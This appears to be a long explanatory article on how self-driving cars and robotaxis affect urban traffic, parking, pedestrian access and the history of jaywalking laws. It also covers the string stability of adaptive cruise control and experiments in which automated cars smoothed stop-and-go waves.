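Mustapha Harb, of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues first tried this with 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, a mix of millennials, families and retirees. They tracked each person for three weeks and provided the chauffeur in the second, for up to 60 hours according to *How might travelers behave with privately-owned AVs?* (Brenneis, 2019). Participants travelled considerably more miles by car that week and made more trips, especially in the evening and over long distances. The chauffeur was alone in the car for a substantial share of the miles.

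A later, larger trial in the Sacramento region gave 43 households a chauffeur for one or two weeks. *Real-World Simulations of Life with an Autonomous Vehicle Suggest Increased Mobility* (Harb, Walker and Malik, 2021) reports that the households' vehicle miles rose by 60%, and that trips with only the chauffeur aboard accounted for more than half of the increase. *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, 2022) adds that the number of trips rose by 25%, and that 85% of the additional trips were empty.

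For a household that used to drive 100 miles, this means 160 miles, of which a little over 30, or about a fifth, are empty. That is a much smaller share than Waymo's. But the households also travelled more themselves, and they used the car for trips they had previously made in other ways. Their transit use fell most, but they also walked and cycled less.

Mileage rose by 121% among retirees and by 137% among the households that had driven least. Much of this extra travel was beneficial. Older and disabled participants said they could at last go out at night, travel long distances and stop planning their days around a bus timetable. A fee or limit that reversed the increase would take away these benefits.

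The sample was small, as the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Study Utilizing a Chauffeur Service to Mimic Fully Automated Vehicle Travel* (2023) notes. The trial was also short, and someone who has a chauffeur for one week may fit in errands and visits that would normally be spread over months, which would exaggerate the increase. On the other hand, nobody had time to move further from work, as some people might if they could sleep during the commute.

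Forty-three households are also too few to slow traffic. If everyone in Sacramento tried to drive 60% more, the roads would fill up and some people would skip some trips. The experiment measured how a few households respond when everyone else drives as before, so it cannot predict total driving in a region where everyone owns an AV. Robotaxi passengers might respond differently because they pay for each ride.

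### Circling instead of parking

After dropping its owner off downtown, an AV has to go somewhere until it is needed again. *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (Millard-Ball, 2019) compares the options using data from San Francisco. For example, an electric AV might take someone to the Ferry Building for three hours. Parking nearby costs $4 an hour, while driving at normal speeds costs about 13 cents a kilometre.

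| What the car does | Distance driven | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Parks nearby | None | $12.00 |
| Goes home, 18.3 km away, and comes back | 36.6 km | $4.76 |
| Drives to free street parking 5.6 km away and comes back | 11.2 km | $1.46 |
| Circles at 2 km/h | 6 km | $1.44 |

Circling costs as little as 48 cents an hour only if the car goes very slowly. At 14 kilometres an hour, the average on downtown San Francisco's main streets in the afternoon peak, it would cost $1.98 an hour. A waiting car is therefore cheaper to run in a traffic jam, and cheaper still if other waiting cars join and slow the traffic further.

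Millard-Ball simulated cars that turn onto the slowest street at each junction unless it is almost completely blocked, with no other traffic on the roads. The cars gathered on the same streets without communicating. By the time there were 4,000 of them, equivalent to less than 15% of the cars that park downtown at the busiest time, their speed had dropped below 2 kilometres an hour. An examiner riding in one of these cars would have seen it drive patiently in a bad traffic jam.

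He then let the car on every trip choose its cheapest option. About 40% would circle, 13% would use free street parking and 8% would go home, while the rest already had free parking. The average cost of parking per trip would fall from $4.66 to $0.48. To estimate how many more people would drive, Millard-Ball assumed an elasticity of −0.3, meaning that a 1% cut in the price of parking raises the number of trips by about 0.3%. The number of trips is then multiplied by

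(0.48 / 4.66)^(−0.3) ≈ 1.98

Adding the distance that cars cover while circling or looking for free spaces, vehicle travel to, from and within downtown would rise by 106%.

A 90% price cut is a very large change to estimate with an elasticity, and other plausible elasticities and circling costs give increases from 62% to 152%. The blog post *No, cars won't circle around in traffic to avoid paying for parking* argues that driving so slowly is illegal and difficult, that it would probably cost quite a bit more than 48 cents an hour, and that parking an AV could become cheaper than that. Millard-Ball accepts that his model leaves out how parking prices and governments would respond, and presents the result as an illustration.

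These objections weaken the prediction of deliberate jams more than the prediction of extra traffic. When Millard-Ball raised the assumed cost of circling to $1.98 an hour, only 6% of the cars circled, but most of the others went to free street parking instead, and total travel still rose by 112%. Cities could prevent much of this increase by charging for street parking everywhere.

Millard-Ball's model is mainly about privately owned cars. A robotaxi company also has to put its cars somewhere when demand is low, but a car stuck in a jam it helped cause cannot reach the next customer. There is no evidence that Waymo deliberately routes its cars into congestion.

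### What has happened in San Francisco

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) attributes about half of the increase in the city's congestion between 2010 and 2016 to ride-hailing, then a new kind of taxi service. METRO Magazine reports that the share was 73% in the downtown financial district, while ride-hailing had little effect in the west and south of the city. Changes to the streets, such as turning a traffic lane into a bus lane, contributed less than 5%.

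These estimates describe something that had already happened. The county's latest congestion report is much more tentative about AVs, saying it is "reasonable to expect" that they may similarly be adding miles and contributing to congestion. The county inferred this from the experience with Uber and Lyft, and has not measured how much of today's congestion comes from Waymo.

Citywide speeds cannot fill that gap. SFCTA's *Congestion Management Program* reports that traffic slowed slightly between 2024 and 2025, while Waymo was growing fast. But the city was also still recovering from the pandemic. *San Francisco Transportation Plan 2050++* (2025) reports 41% fewer weekday trips to, from and within the city in 2023 than in 2019, with a larger share of them by car. Traffic will slow as people come back, with or without robotaxis. In a local trial that set operating hours for Waymo and for premium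 Uber and Lyft cars, the city's transport agency, SFMTA, found that transit travel times were virtually the same in October 2025 as in July.

### What more traffic does to a street

Busy traffic can separate people from the shops, services and neighbours across the road, even if every driver obeys the law. Researchers call this community severance. In a 1972 study, Donald Appleyard and Mark Lintell compared three residential streets in San Francisco that carried about 2,000, 8,000 and 16,000 vehicles a day. Residents of the quietest street had on average three friends and six acquaintances there, compared with about one friend and three acquaintances on the busiest, where fewer residents treated the street as part of their home.

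Appleyard and Lintell interviewed only about a dozen people on each street. People who value their neighbours may choose quiet streets, so traffic may have caused only part of the difference. Traffic's effect would build up over years as children stopped playing outside and older people began running errands only on their own side of the road.

A modest increase in traffic lengthens the wait to cross most on streets that are already busy. By the waiting-time formula for random traffic, 10% more cars would lengthen the average wait from 57 to 77 seconds on a street with 1,800 cars an hour, but by only about a second on a street with 600. Robotaxis gather where demand is high, which tends to be on busy streets with many pedestrians. But stopping an empty car with no ride assigned delays no rider, so a company would lose almost nothing by having it stop for every waiting pedestrian.

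### When the total would fall

Shared fleets could still leave a city with far fewer cars. Millard-Ball cites several models in which the need for parking falls by up to about 90% if all AVs are shared, and one in which each shared AV makes almost eleven parking spaces unnecessary. The Sacramento trial gives this some support, since households with their own cars drove them 53% less when they also had a chauffeured car. A city that removed a row of parked cars could widen the pavements and shorten the distance people have to cross.

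But fewer parked cars doesn't mean fewer moving ones. A robotaxi that serves ten people in turn still drives all ten trips, as well as the distance between them. Suppose that a household drove M miles a year before giving up its car and now rides R miles in robotaxis, and that a share e of all robotaxi miles is empty. The robotaxis drive R/(1 − e) miles to serve it, so traffic falls only if

R < (1 − e) × M

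The household has to cut its travel by car by a larger percentage than the fleet's empty share. At the summer 2026 level, that means traveling 48% less by car. If Waymo lowered its empty share to 20%, a cut of just over 20% would be enough.

Some households might well travel less by car if they used robotaxis instead of owning one. A car owner has already paid for the car, so another trip costs little more than electricity and wear, whereas a robotaxi passenger pays the full price every time and may decide to walk. Passengers could also reduce traffic by sharing rides with strangers, but Abdelhalim found that the average number of passengers per trip has stayed around 1.4 since the service began. If some people took robotaxis instead of buses, their trips would offset part of the reduction in traffic.

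A fee on empty miles could help reduce them. Waymo pays to run its empty cars, as it says, but it doesn't pay for the time that other people lose because of them. At Millard-Ball's 13 cents a kilometre, the empty miles of the third quarter would have cost about 82 cents per ride. The real cost was surely higher, since robotaxis carry expensive equipment and need remote assistance about five times per 1,000 miles. This cost did not stop the empty share from rising by nearly seven percentage points in one quarter. A fee of 50 cents per empty mile would have added about $2 to each ride, giving Waymo a stronger reason to park cars or keep fewer on the road.

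A fee based only on distance would have little effect on a car that circles at 2 kilometres an hour. Even at $1 a kilometre, circling would cost $2.48 an hour, still less than the $4 for parking. Millard-Ball therefore proposes two charges, one for the time a vehicle occupies the street, whether parked or moving, and one for distance or energy use. In his example, a time charge of $3.52 an hour would remove the advantage of circling over parking. He adds that a surcharge on empty vehicles could also discourage sending them home.

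A similar proposal, in a report for the New York City Council, would charge ride-hail companies for the time their cars spend without a paying passenger in Manhattan south of 96th Street, so that they stop stockpiling cars there. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* recommends that the city evaluate fees for robotaxis and consider limiting them in dense commercial areas with good transit. Harb and colleagues suggest allowances for older people, disabled people and low-income households, who may have the most to gain from AVs. They also advise governments to act before AVs are widespread. Millard-Ball argues that acting early is easier politically, because a new charge meets less opposition while hardly anybody has to pay it.

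## Laws and barriers that move walkers out of the way

A city with too much traffic can restrict cars, for example by charging a fee on empty robotaxis, or it can restrict pedestrians. American cities chose to restrict pedestrians in the 1920s to make room for cars, and several writers expect self-driving cars to bring back the pressure to do this.

### When the street was open to everyone

Much of what is known about this change comes from Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia. According to his *Street Rivals* (2007), most city people around 1910 regarded the street as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. Children played there and vendors sold from pushcarts. Even many motorists accepted that a driver who went faster than a horse was responsible for any resulting harm. The typical state speed limit in cities was 10 mph in 1906. Judges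 mostly sided with pedestrians, and one in Illinois struck down a city's rule requiring people to cross at right angles or on a crosswalk.

More than 210,000 Americans probably died in traffic in the 1920s, and about three quarters of those killed in cities were on foot. Many residents wanted slower cars. In 1923, more than a tenth of Cincinnati's population, 42,000 people, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 mph. Local car businesses paid for a large campaign against the idea, and voters rejected it by about seven to one.

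Norton argues that this scare, more than anything else, convinced the car industry that it had to change what people thought streets were for. A car limited to the speed of a horse was hardly worth buying. Car sales had also dropped in 1923 and 1924, according to a 2009 review of Norton's book *Fighting Traffic* in Automobile and American Life. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had seen the danger earlier. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* quotes him warning his colleagues of "almost unbearable restrictions" unless they could persuade city people that streets are for vehicles.

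### How crossing the street became an offence

Laws alone had not kept pedestrians out of the roadway. In 1912, Kansas City became the first American city to arrest jaywalkers, according to Bunk's *Peter Norton*, but when police there tried to keep people out of the road, some women hit the officers with parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement. Cities painted crosswalks, but most pedestrians ignored them.

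Ridicule worked better. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. The word is older than the industry's campaign and first referred to people who got in the way of other pedestrians. Motor clubs, safety councils and police gave it its modern meaning. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1921, Boy Scouts handed cards to people who crossed in the wrong place. At a safety parade in New York, a clown playing a jaywalker let a slow Model T run into him repeatedly.

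The industry also influenced the news. Its main trade association sent newspapers blank forms for reporting accidents, then used the completed forms to publish its own statistics on who was to blame. Before any forms had come back, George Graham, who ran the effort, announced that pedestrians caused most accidents. Norton searched five major newspapers and found 124 articles from 1924 that used "jaywalker" or a related word, more than in all the years up to 1922 combined.

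Los Angeles turned the new attitude into law. In 1924 the Los Angeles Traffic Commission, a private coalition dominated by car interests, hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard graduate student, to work on the city's traffic problem. The commission's president, Paul Hoffman, was the top regional salesman for the carmaker Studebaker. According to Streetsblog USA's *Why Americans Don't Walk* (2025), Hoffman said he wanted the resulting ordinance in order to sell more cars.

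The ordinance, which took effect in January 1925, required pedestrians on downtown streets to stay within crosswalks and obey the signals. The local automobile club arranged nightly radio talks about the rules, and police mostly whistled at offenders instead of fining them, so that bystanders would laugh. Cities across the country copied the code.

Where there was no signal, pedestrians had the right to stop oncoming cars by raising a hand. The Los Angeles Times noted that nobody used this right, because no pedestrian believed the cars would stop. If cars had reliably stopped, the same rule would have given people on foot much more freedom to cross.

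### What other historians emphasise

Others give the industry less credit. In a study of Los Angeles, Scott Bottles concluded that the public chose to make room for cars because people preferred driving to taking the streetcar. Clay McShane emphasised city planners, who wanted to rebuild cities around the car for reasons of their own. The conflict also began before cars, since electric streetcars already endangered pedestrians in the late nineteenth century.

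The record from Los Angeles partly supports each of these views. The city held no referendum on the 1925 ordinance, but voters did approve a bond to build pedestrian tunnels near schools. The automobile club proposed the bond and picked the first 40 sites. The tunnels protected children and let traffic move faster. Norton acknowledges that newspapers friendly to cars may simply have agreed with their readers.

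By 1930 most people agreed that a pedestrian who held up cars was a jaywalker, but many people still crossed wherever they thought it was safe. *Persistent pedestrianism* (2019) traces advocacy for people on foot from the 1920s to the 1960s.

The campaign's effect is hard to separate from that of fear, which also kept people off the road. Drivers could force people off the road wherever no police officer was watching, and parents taught their children to keep out of the way. An AV company could pay for publicity and lobbying, as the car industry did, but its cars are much less frightening.

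### The argument that it could happen again

The prediction is that people will obstruct AVs because the cars always stop, and that delayed passengers and operators will press cities to keep people off the road. Walking would then become slower and harder.

*The Nightmare Scenario*, written under the name apperceptive by the founder of an AV software start-up, describes most of this chain. People may see a death caused by a human driver as an understandable tragedy, but when a robotaxi kills somebody, they see a robot owned by a multinational corporation. The company therefore cannot let its cars proceed when it is unclear what a pedestrian intends to do. But nobody would want to ride in a car that keeps stopping, so the company's wealthy early customers would ask the city for help, as motorists did a century ago.

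Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, warned in City Monitor that accommodating driverless cars could make life harder for everyone else. He argued that the cars work best where pedestrians behave predictably. Cruise had only 30 driverless cars in San Francisco at the time.

The 1920s are an imperfect precedent for this chain, because fast cars were killing pedestrians then, rather than pedestrians exploiting cautious cars. The industry organised when voters threatened to slow cars down. A closer modern parallel would be a proposed law making AVs drive more slowly or yield to everyone at the kerb. If the history is a guide, the industry's response to such a law would reveal more than its response to the occasional person who blocks a car.

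### People who block robotaxis

People block robotaxis on foot, sometimes with frightened passengers inside. *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, a March 2026 New York Times article by Griffith, describes one such attack in San Francisco that January. A man crossed in front of Doug Fulop's Waymo, turned back, punched the windows and threatened to kill the three passengers for giving money to a robot. Waymo's support staff told them the company would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, he moved away, and the car drove off. A police report supported Fulop's account.

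In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo for around five minutes and demanded that the passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, open up. He thought he was safer than he would have been with a human driver, who might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. In 2024, a man in San Francisco tried to cover the sensors of a stopped car while passengers were inside. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports another attack that left a passenger unable to get away.

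Most of these attackers were angry or looking for trouble, and none was simply trying to cross the street, so the attacks are poor evidence about ordinary pedestrians. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) says San Franciscans have all seen or heard of someone taunting a Waymo, which suggests milder cases are fairly common, though no one appears to have counted them.

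Some people also have good reasons to block a self-driving car. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT, describes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) how he did so on his own street in November 2025. A delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out beyond the side of his truck. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and each time Brooks walked straight at it until it backed off. He believed that it had not detected the driver and might have injured him. A law against obstructing AVs would need an exception for people who block a car to protect someone, but the car's record might show only a man repeatedly blocking its path.

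### How much time the cars lose

Waymo calls attacks like the one on Fulop rare, and it gave 15 million rides in 2025. If people had blocked one ride in 10,000 for five minutes, there would have been 1,500 such incidents that year, far more than the press has reported, but the average delay would have been only 0.03 seconds per ride. Stopping for two ordinary pedestrians per ride, at 8 seconds each, would delay each ride by 16 seconds, more than 500 times as much.

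Harassment therefore gives companies almost no reason to want fences for the sake of speed, but it could still matter because it frightens riders. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy. But he wanted Waymo to act when someone threatens its riders, and he didn't ask the city to keep people off the street.

Ordinary crossings could delay a fleet much more, but so far they have not made its service unattractive. Waymo's service has grown fast, so apperceptive was wrong, at least at today's level of traffic, to expect that nobody would put up with such a car. Waymo has also made its cars more assertive, which is a cheaper remedy than barriers. Manufacturers can also disguise the cars. Brooks's 2017 IEEE Spectrum article *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People* reports that one manufacturer made its automated test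 cars look like ordinary models because it feared that human drivers would bully them.

These remedies can also reduce pedestrian access, but a company can apply them without asking a city for anything, so a campaign for separation is less likely in the near future.

### Proposals to keep people and AVs apart

No city appears to have closed a street to pedestrians, or built a fence, footbridge or underpass, because of AVs. Most proposals to do so have so far come from individuals with no power to carry them out.

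The bluntest proposal came from an unnamed venture capitalist at one of the start-up's early pitch meetings. He asked why AVs needed to coexist with people at all. When the founders answered that there would always be pedestrians, he suggested moving them to new underpasses and overpasses. apperceptive says that serious suggestions to give the roads over to AVs are fairly common, but that the industry does not generally see this as the best solution. This is one person's recollection of a private meeting, so it is evidence that the idea exists, but not that anyone is campaigning for it.

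The newsletter Changing Lanes considers a more detailed version, in which cities reserve some main roads for AVs and protect them with kerbs, bollards or fences. People would cross these roads only at designated points. In return, pedestrians and slow-moving AVs would share the smaller streets. It concludes that this would take too long in existing cities, though it might work in a new one. A reader replied that the plan would probably lead to more policing, fences and footbridges, and worse conditions for pedestrians.

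The newsletter also considers automated fines, with robotaxis filming people who obstruct them and software identifying those people by their faces. It rejects the idea as politically impossible in the West, partly because AV companies know that a city or state could ban them if they provoked the public. California has instead moved towards penalties for the companies. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has signed a law under which operators will face fines from July 2028 if their cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

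Others would ask people to behave better. In 2018 Andrew Ng, an AI researcher on the board of the self-driving start-up Drive.ai, said that the industry should work with governments to ask people to be lawful and considerate. Changing Lanes also prefers social pressure, and suggests that a blocked robotaxi could sound a loud alarm, or that a remote employee could tell the person over a loudspeaker to step away. This would embarrass the person in front of a crowd, as the police whistles in Los Angeles did, but the crowd around Fulop's attacker cheered him on.

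### How Brooks's forecasts have fared

Brooks expected AVs to be separated from pedestrians because the two would mix so badly. In an early 2017 blog post, he wrote that AVs would be timid, that pedestrians might tease them by pretending to step off the kerb, and that an AV could be stuck for hours at a busy crosswalk near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He therefore thought AVs would start out in places without pedestrians, such as parking garages. Driverless ride-hailing would come somewhat later, in areas where people reliably obeyed walk signals.

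Brooks was right that the cars would be timid and that some people would treat them with contempt. But robotaxis did not need streets without pedestrians, and they now drive all over San Francisco among people who cross where they like. At the start of 2018, he added dated forecasts, which he reviews every January.

| Forecast | Brooks's date | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane only for cars in driverless mode | 2021 at the earliest | Brooks lists no example |
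| A lane where such cars communicate and drive faster and closer together than people may | 2024 at the earliest | None by January 2024, when Brooks knew of no plans for the equipment |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major US city | 2032 at the earliest | Brooks says San Francisco had something close to this by January 2025, with remote human help |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable district | Between 2027 and 2031 | Not yet due |
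| Most US cities do so in most of their downtown | 2045 at the earliest | Not yet due |

The service that had to mix with pedestrians arrived about eight years before his earliest date, while the lanes reserved for AVs have not appeared. If AVs needed separation to work, we would expect the lanes to have come first. The district closed to human drivers is still possible, but it would not necessarily exclude pedestrians. It might even suit them, if the city used the old parking space for wider pavements rather than more traffic.

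### What a barrier does to a crossing

If a city separated people from AVs, the effect on pedestrians would depend on the design. A footbridge 5.5 metres above the road needs a ramp at least 66 metres long on each side, because American accessibility rules normally allow a slope of no more than 1 in 12. On the 8.4-metre street from the waiting-time examples, anyone who cannot use stairs would have to travel about 140 metres to get across. The slower walker in those examples, who covers 0.8 metres per second, would need almost three minutes.

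A fence is no better for someone in the middle of a block. If the crossings are 200 metres apart, she has to walk 100 metres to one of them and 100 metres back on the other side. This adds more than four minutes to her trip, not counting any wait for the signal. Half the people on the block would face a detour of more than 100 metres.

These barriers would still be better for her than waiting 27 minutes for a gap on the busiest street in those examples. But a signal with a maximum wait of 40 seconds would get her across in under a minute and cost much less than a bridge.

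Barriers would also make each car look better in tests. A robotaxi on a fenced road would meet hardly any pedestrians, so it would brake less, finish its rides sooner and probably hit fewer people.

### Cities that are giving streets back

Recent laws have mostly loosened restrictions on jaywalking. Virginia voted in 2020 to bar police from stopping people for jaywalking alone. California's Freedom to Walk Act and a similar change in Denver followed in 2023. New York City legalised jaywalking in 2024, although people who cross outside a crosswalk must still yield to traffic that has the right of way.

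Changing Lanes says that supporters of these reforms mainly wanted to take away a power that police were abusing. The reforms were not a response to AVs, but they make the 1920s solution harder to repeat, because a city that has just stopped fining people for crossing the street would have to bring the fines back to protect robotaxis.

California's law could also become more lenient toward pedestrians as AVs spread. Police there may stop someone for crossing outside a crosswalk only if a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of a collision. That danger depends partly on how reliably the approaching car will stop. If AVs became dependable enough and pedestrians could recognise them, police might no longer be allowed to stop someone for stepping out in front of one at a reasonable distance. No court appears to have considered the question.

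People who are legally allowed to cross anywhere still need a gap in the traffic or a car that yields. In Los Angeles in 1925, pedestrians had the right to stop cars but did not dare to use it. On a busy street with no signal, a car that yields may help pedestrians more than a change in the law.

AVs could also make low speed limits easier to enforce. Human drivers often ignore a limit of 15 mph, but a company can program its whole fleet to obey one. Every robotaxi already has, in effect, the speed governor that Cincinnati's voters rejected in 1923, and a city could ask for a lower setting in some districts. Changing Lanes cites Barcelona, which keeps through traffic on the roads around its neighbourhoods and slows the cars inside them, and Paris, which it says is moving in the same direction more slowly. Barcelona's scheme resembles the walkable centres that Adam Millard-Ball hoped for,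 and it started without robotaxis, so a city does not have to wait for them.

In 2020, San Francisco barred private cars from much of Market Street, its main downtown street. In 2025, it let Waymo's robotaxis back onto the street, along with premium Uber and Lyft cars, but kept the ban on ordinary drivers. People can still walk along Market Street and cross it, so the robotaxis have not displaced pedestrians there.

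## Cars that follow each other and amplify a slowdown

Even on freeways, where there are no pedestrians, traffic sometimes slows to a crawl and then speeds up again without a crash, roadworks or merging lanes. These phantom jams are the best-measured example of an effect produced by a line of cars rather than by any single car in it.

### How a jam starts without a cause

In 2008 the Japanese physicist Yuki Sugiyama and his colleagues reported producing such a jam on purpose. According to Plus' *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, 22 cars drove around a single-lane circuit 230 metres long, at first at a steady 30 kilometres an hour. Each had about 10.5 metres of road, including the length of the car. Then a wave of slow traffic formed and travelled backwards around the circle. Some cars almost stopped, and others sped up to 40 kilometres an hour to catch the car in front.

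The circuit had no bottleneck, so the jam came from the driving itself. Nobody holds a perfectly steady speed. When one driver slows a little, the driver behind notices slightly late and has to brake harder, and the next driver harder still. In light traffic the space between cars absorbs these slowdowns, but above a certain density they grow. The jam moves backwards because cars leave it at the front while others join at the back.

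### String stability

A line of cars is string stable if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car. If each car slows by g times as much as the car ahead of it, the nth follower slows by gⁿ times as much as the lead car.

Suppose each car's slowdown is g times that of the car ahead, and the lead car slows by 3 mph. If g is 1.1, the twentieth follower slows by 20 mph, which is 6.7 times the original slowdown. If g is 0.9, it slows by about a third of 1 mph, or 0.12 times the original. The first follower slows by 3.3 mph in one case and 2.7 mph in the other, a difference its passengers would hardly notice. The formula works only for small disturbances, because a car cannot slow any further once it has stopped. Real waves stop growing once the cars in them are stopping and starting.

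Whether a car amplifies a slowdown depends on how quickly it responds and how far behind it follows. Suppose the car ahead slows by 3 metres per second and stays at the new speed. A follower set to stay 1.5 seconds behind now needs 4.5 metres less distance. Until it slows down too, it gets 3 metres closer every second. If its response lags by 1.5 seconds, it ends up at exactly the right distance. If it lags by 3 seconds, it ends up 4.5 metres too close and must drive more slowly than the car ahead for a while to drop back. The next car in line must then respond to a bigger slowdown.

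A longer following distance therefore makes a line of cars more stable, and a slower response makes it less stable. The response time includes the time the sensors need and the time the car takes to change speed.

### Road tests of cruise control

The best road measurements come from cars with adaptive cruise control, a driver-assistance system that holds a set speed and slows the car when necessary to keep its distance from the car ahead. Many new cars have it. These cars are not AVs, because a person steers and remains responsible, but the system does control their speed in traffic.

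In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 models from two makes over more than 1,200 miles. A lead car made a fixed series of speed changes, including brief drops of 6 to 20 mph, while the test car followed using adaptive cruise control. Satellite receivers recorded the speeds and positions of both cars.

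The manufacturers keep their software secret, so Gunter and colleagues fitted a simple model to each car's behaviour:

acceleration = k₁ × (distance − desired distance) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The desired distance is a fixed length plus t seconds of travel at the car's own speed. k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to a deviation from that distance and to a difference in speed. The full model also includes a delay before the car reacts to what is ahead.

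Without the delay, g can be worked out directly. Suppose that the car ahead speeds up and slows down in a regular rhythm with angular frequency ω, where a larger ω means a quicker rhythm. Then

g² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁t + k₂)²ω²)

and g stays at or below 1 for every rhythm only if

k₁t² + 2k₂t ≥ 2

Gunter and colleagues fitted the model to each car at its shortest and longest following settings, 14 combinations in all. The best, a compact SUV at its longest setting, reaches only 0.89 on the left-hand side. These cars would therefore amplify some disturbances even with instant sensors, and the fitted delays of 0.15 to 0.99 seconds make the amplification worse. The main reason is that the cars respond gently, which is comfortable for their passengers but forces cars further back to brake. Judging by k₂ alone, they take between 3 and 9 seconds to remove about two thirds of a speed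 difference, while the longest following time is about 2 seconds.

All 14 combinations were string unstable. To check this on the road, Gunter and colleagues lined up seven identical sedans behind a lead car, all on their shortest following setting. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car behind it braked more than the one in front, until the last had slowed by 25 mph. The last car was then below its cruise control's minimum speed, so the system handed control back to the driver.

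When the drop in speed grows from 6 to 25 mph over seven followers, each car slows on average by about 1.23 times as much as the car ahead (g ≈ 1.23). At that rate, the first follower would slow by 7.4 mph, which looks like ordinary driving, and the eleventh would stop completely.

A string-unstable car can amplify some speed changes and damp others. In the fitted model of the sedan from the line test, a speed change that repeats every 6 seconds shrinks to about a third as it passes through one car, while one that repeats every 35 seconds grows by 28%. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) had similarly found that the cruise control of a 2015 luxury electric car was string unstable but still damped some disturbances in simulated lines of moderate size.

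The tests also don't show that cruise control makes traffic worse. Human drivers cause phantom jams too, and Gunter and colleagues caution that the commercial systems might amplify disturbances less than people do, a comparison they left for later work. The cars tested are now eight years old, and newer systems may behave better.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the string stability of a robotaxi. Robotaxis might do well, since they can see past the car ahead and their makers control every part of the response. But simulations that predict smoother traffic often assume that they do well instead of measuring it. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2017), in *Collective behavior and emergent risks*, found that a road full of AVs could carry nearly 20% more traffic at its peak than one full of human drivers. They had given the AVs a response time of 0.1 seconds and the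 humans 2 seconds.

Whether self-driving cars amplify slowdowns matters little for robotaxis for now. Long lines of them are rare, and while Waymo's freeway rides are suspended, its passengers travel on streets where traffic lights regularly interrupt the flow. It will matter more if large fleets return to the freeways.

### One car that calms the others

If cars in a line differ, the total amplification is the product of their separate values of g. Twenty drivers who each amplify a disturbance by 4% together more than double it, but in principle a single car with a g of 0.45 would cancel that growth.

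Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tried this on a circular track 260 metres around, with 21 or 22 cars. One was a University of Arizona test car whose software could control its speed while a person steered. The other drivers knew this car would switch between manual and automatic control, but not when. The researchers told them to drive as if in rush-hour traffic and to "put an emphasis on catching up" whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth out the waves themselves.

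The software held a set speed close to the traffic's average and slowed down only when safety required it. When the car ahead sped up, the test car let the gap grow, and the gap shrank again when the car ahead braked. This gave the drivers behind a steadily moving car to follow.

In the first experiment, a wave appeared after 79 seconds, and the software took over at 126 seconds. Stern and colleagues then varied the set speed.

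| Who controlled the test car's speed | Spread of speeds (standard deviation) | Fuel per 100 km | Hard braking per car per km | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, with a wave | 3.31 m/s | 24.6 litres | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| Software, set to 6.5 m/s | 1.69 m/s | 18.0 litres | 3.45 | 1,780 |
| Software, set to 7.0 m/s | 0.67 m/s | 15.0 litres | 0.21 | 1,915 |
| Software, set to 7.5 m/s | 0.64 m/s | 14.1 litres | 0.12 | 2,085 |
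| Software, set to 8.0 m/s | 1.56 m/s | 17.7 litres | 2.50 | 1,952 |
| Software, back to 7.5 m/s | 1.14 m/s | 16.7 litres | 0.31 | 1,938 |
| Driver again | 1.44 m/s | 17.4 litres | 2.95 | 2,133 |

At 7.5 metres per second, the test car matched the average speed almost exactly and the wave nearly disappeared. At 8 metres per second, about 1 mph more, it was faster than the traffic, so it kept having to brake, and the wave came back.

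The wave also started to return when the driver took back control. In a second experiment, a trained driver took the software's place, holding a speed that an observer had calculated, and halved the spread of speeds. The benefit comes from how the car is driven, and automation mainly makes that way of driving easier to sustain.

The three experiments give strong evidence for less braking, with reductions of 74% to 99%, but weaker evidence that more cars get through. Stern and colleagues report a 14% gain in flow in the first experiment, but they compare the wave with the best period of control, and flow was highest after the driver had taken over again. In the third experiment, in which the software calculated the average speed itself, flow fell by 2.5%.

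A circular track also makes the method look more effective than it would be on an ordinary road, because the controlled car's effect passes back through the cars behind it until it reaches the car in front, and nobody can change lanes to fill the gap it leaves.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, a consortium of universities and carmakers called CIRCLES tested the idea on a real freeway. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the consortium put 100 cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. It used ordinary cars with modified cruise control and hired more than 150 people to drive them. The 276 cameras on tall poles along a four-mile section of the road recorded the path of every vehicle there.

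A central computer combined reports from the 100 cars with commercial traffic data that was about three minutes old. It estimated where traffic was slowing and sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. Software in each car then adjusted the speed. In the 97 Nissans, it did this by electronically pressing the cruise control buttons on the steering wheel, because Nissan's system blocked more direct commands.

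The controlled cars were only about 1% to 3% of the traffic. Lee and colleagues report that the controllers were engaged 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% on 17 November, when the drivers were more comfortable with them and the data link worked better.

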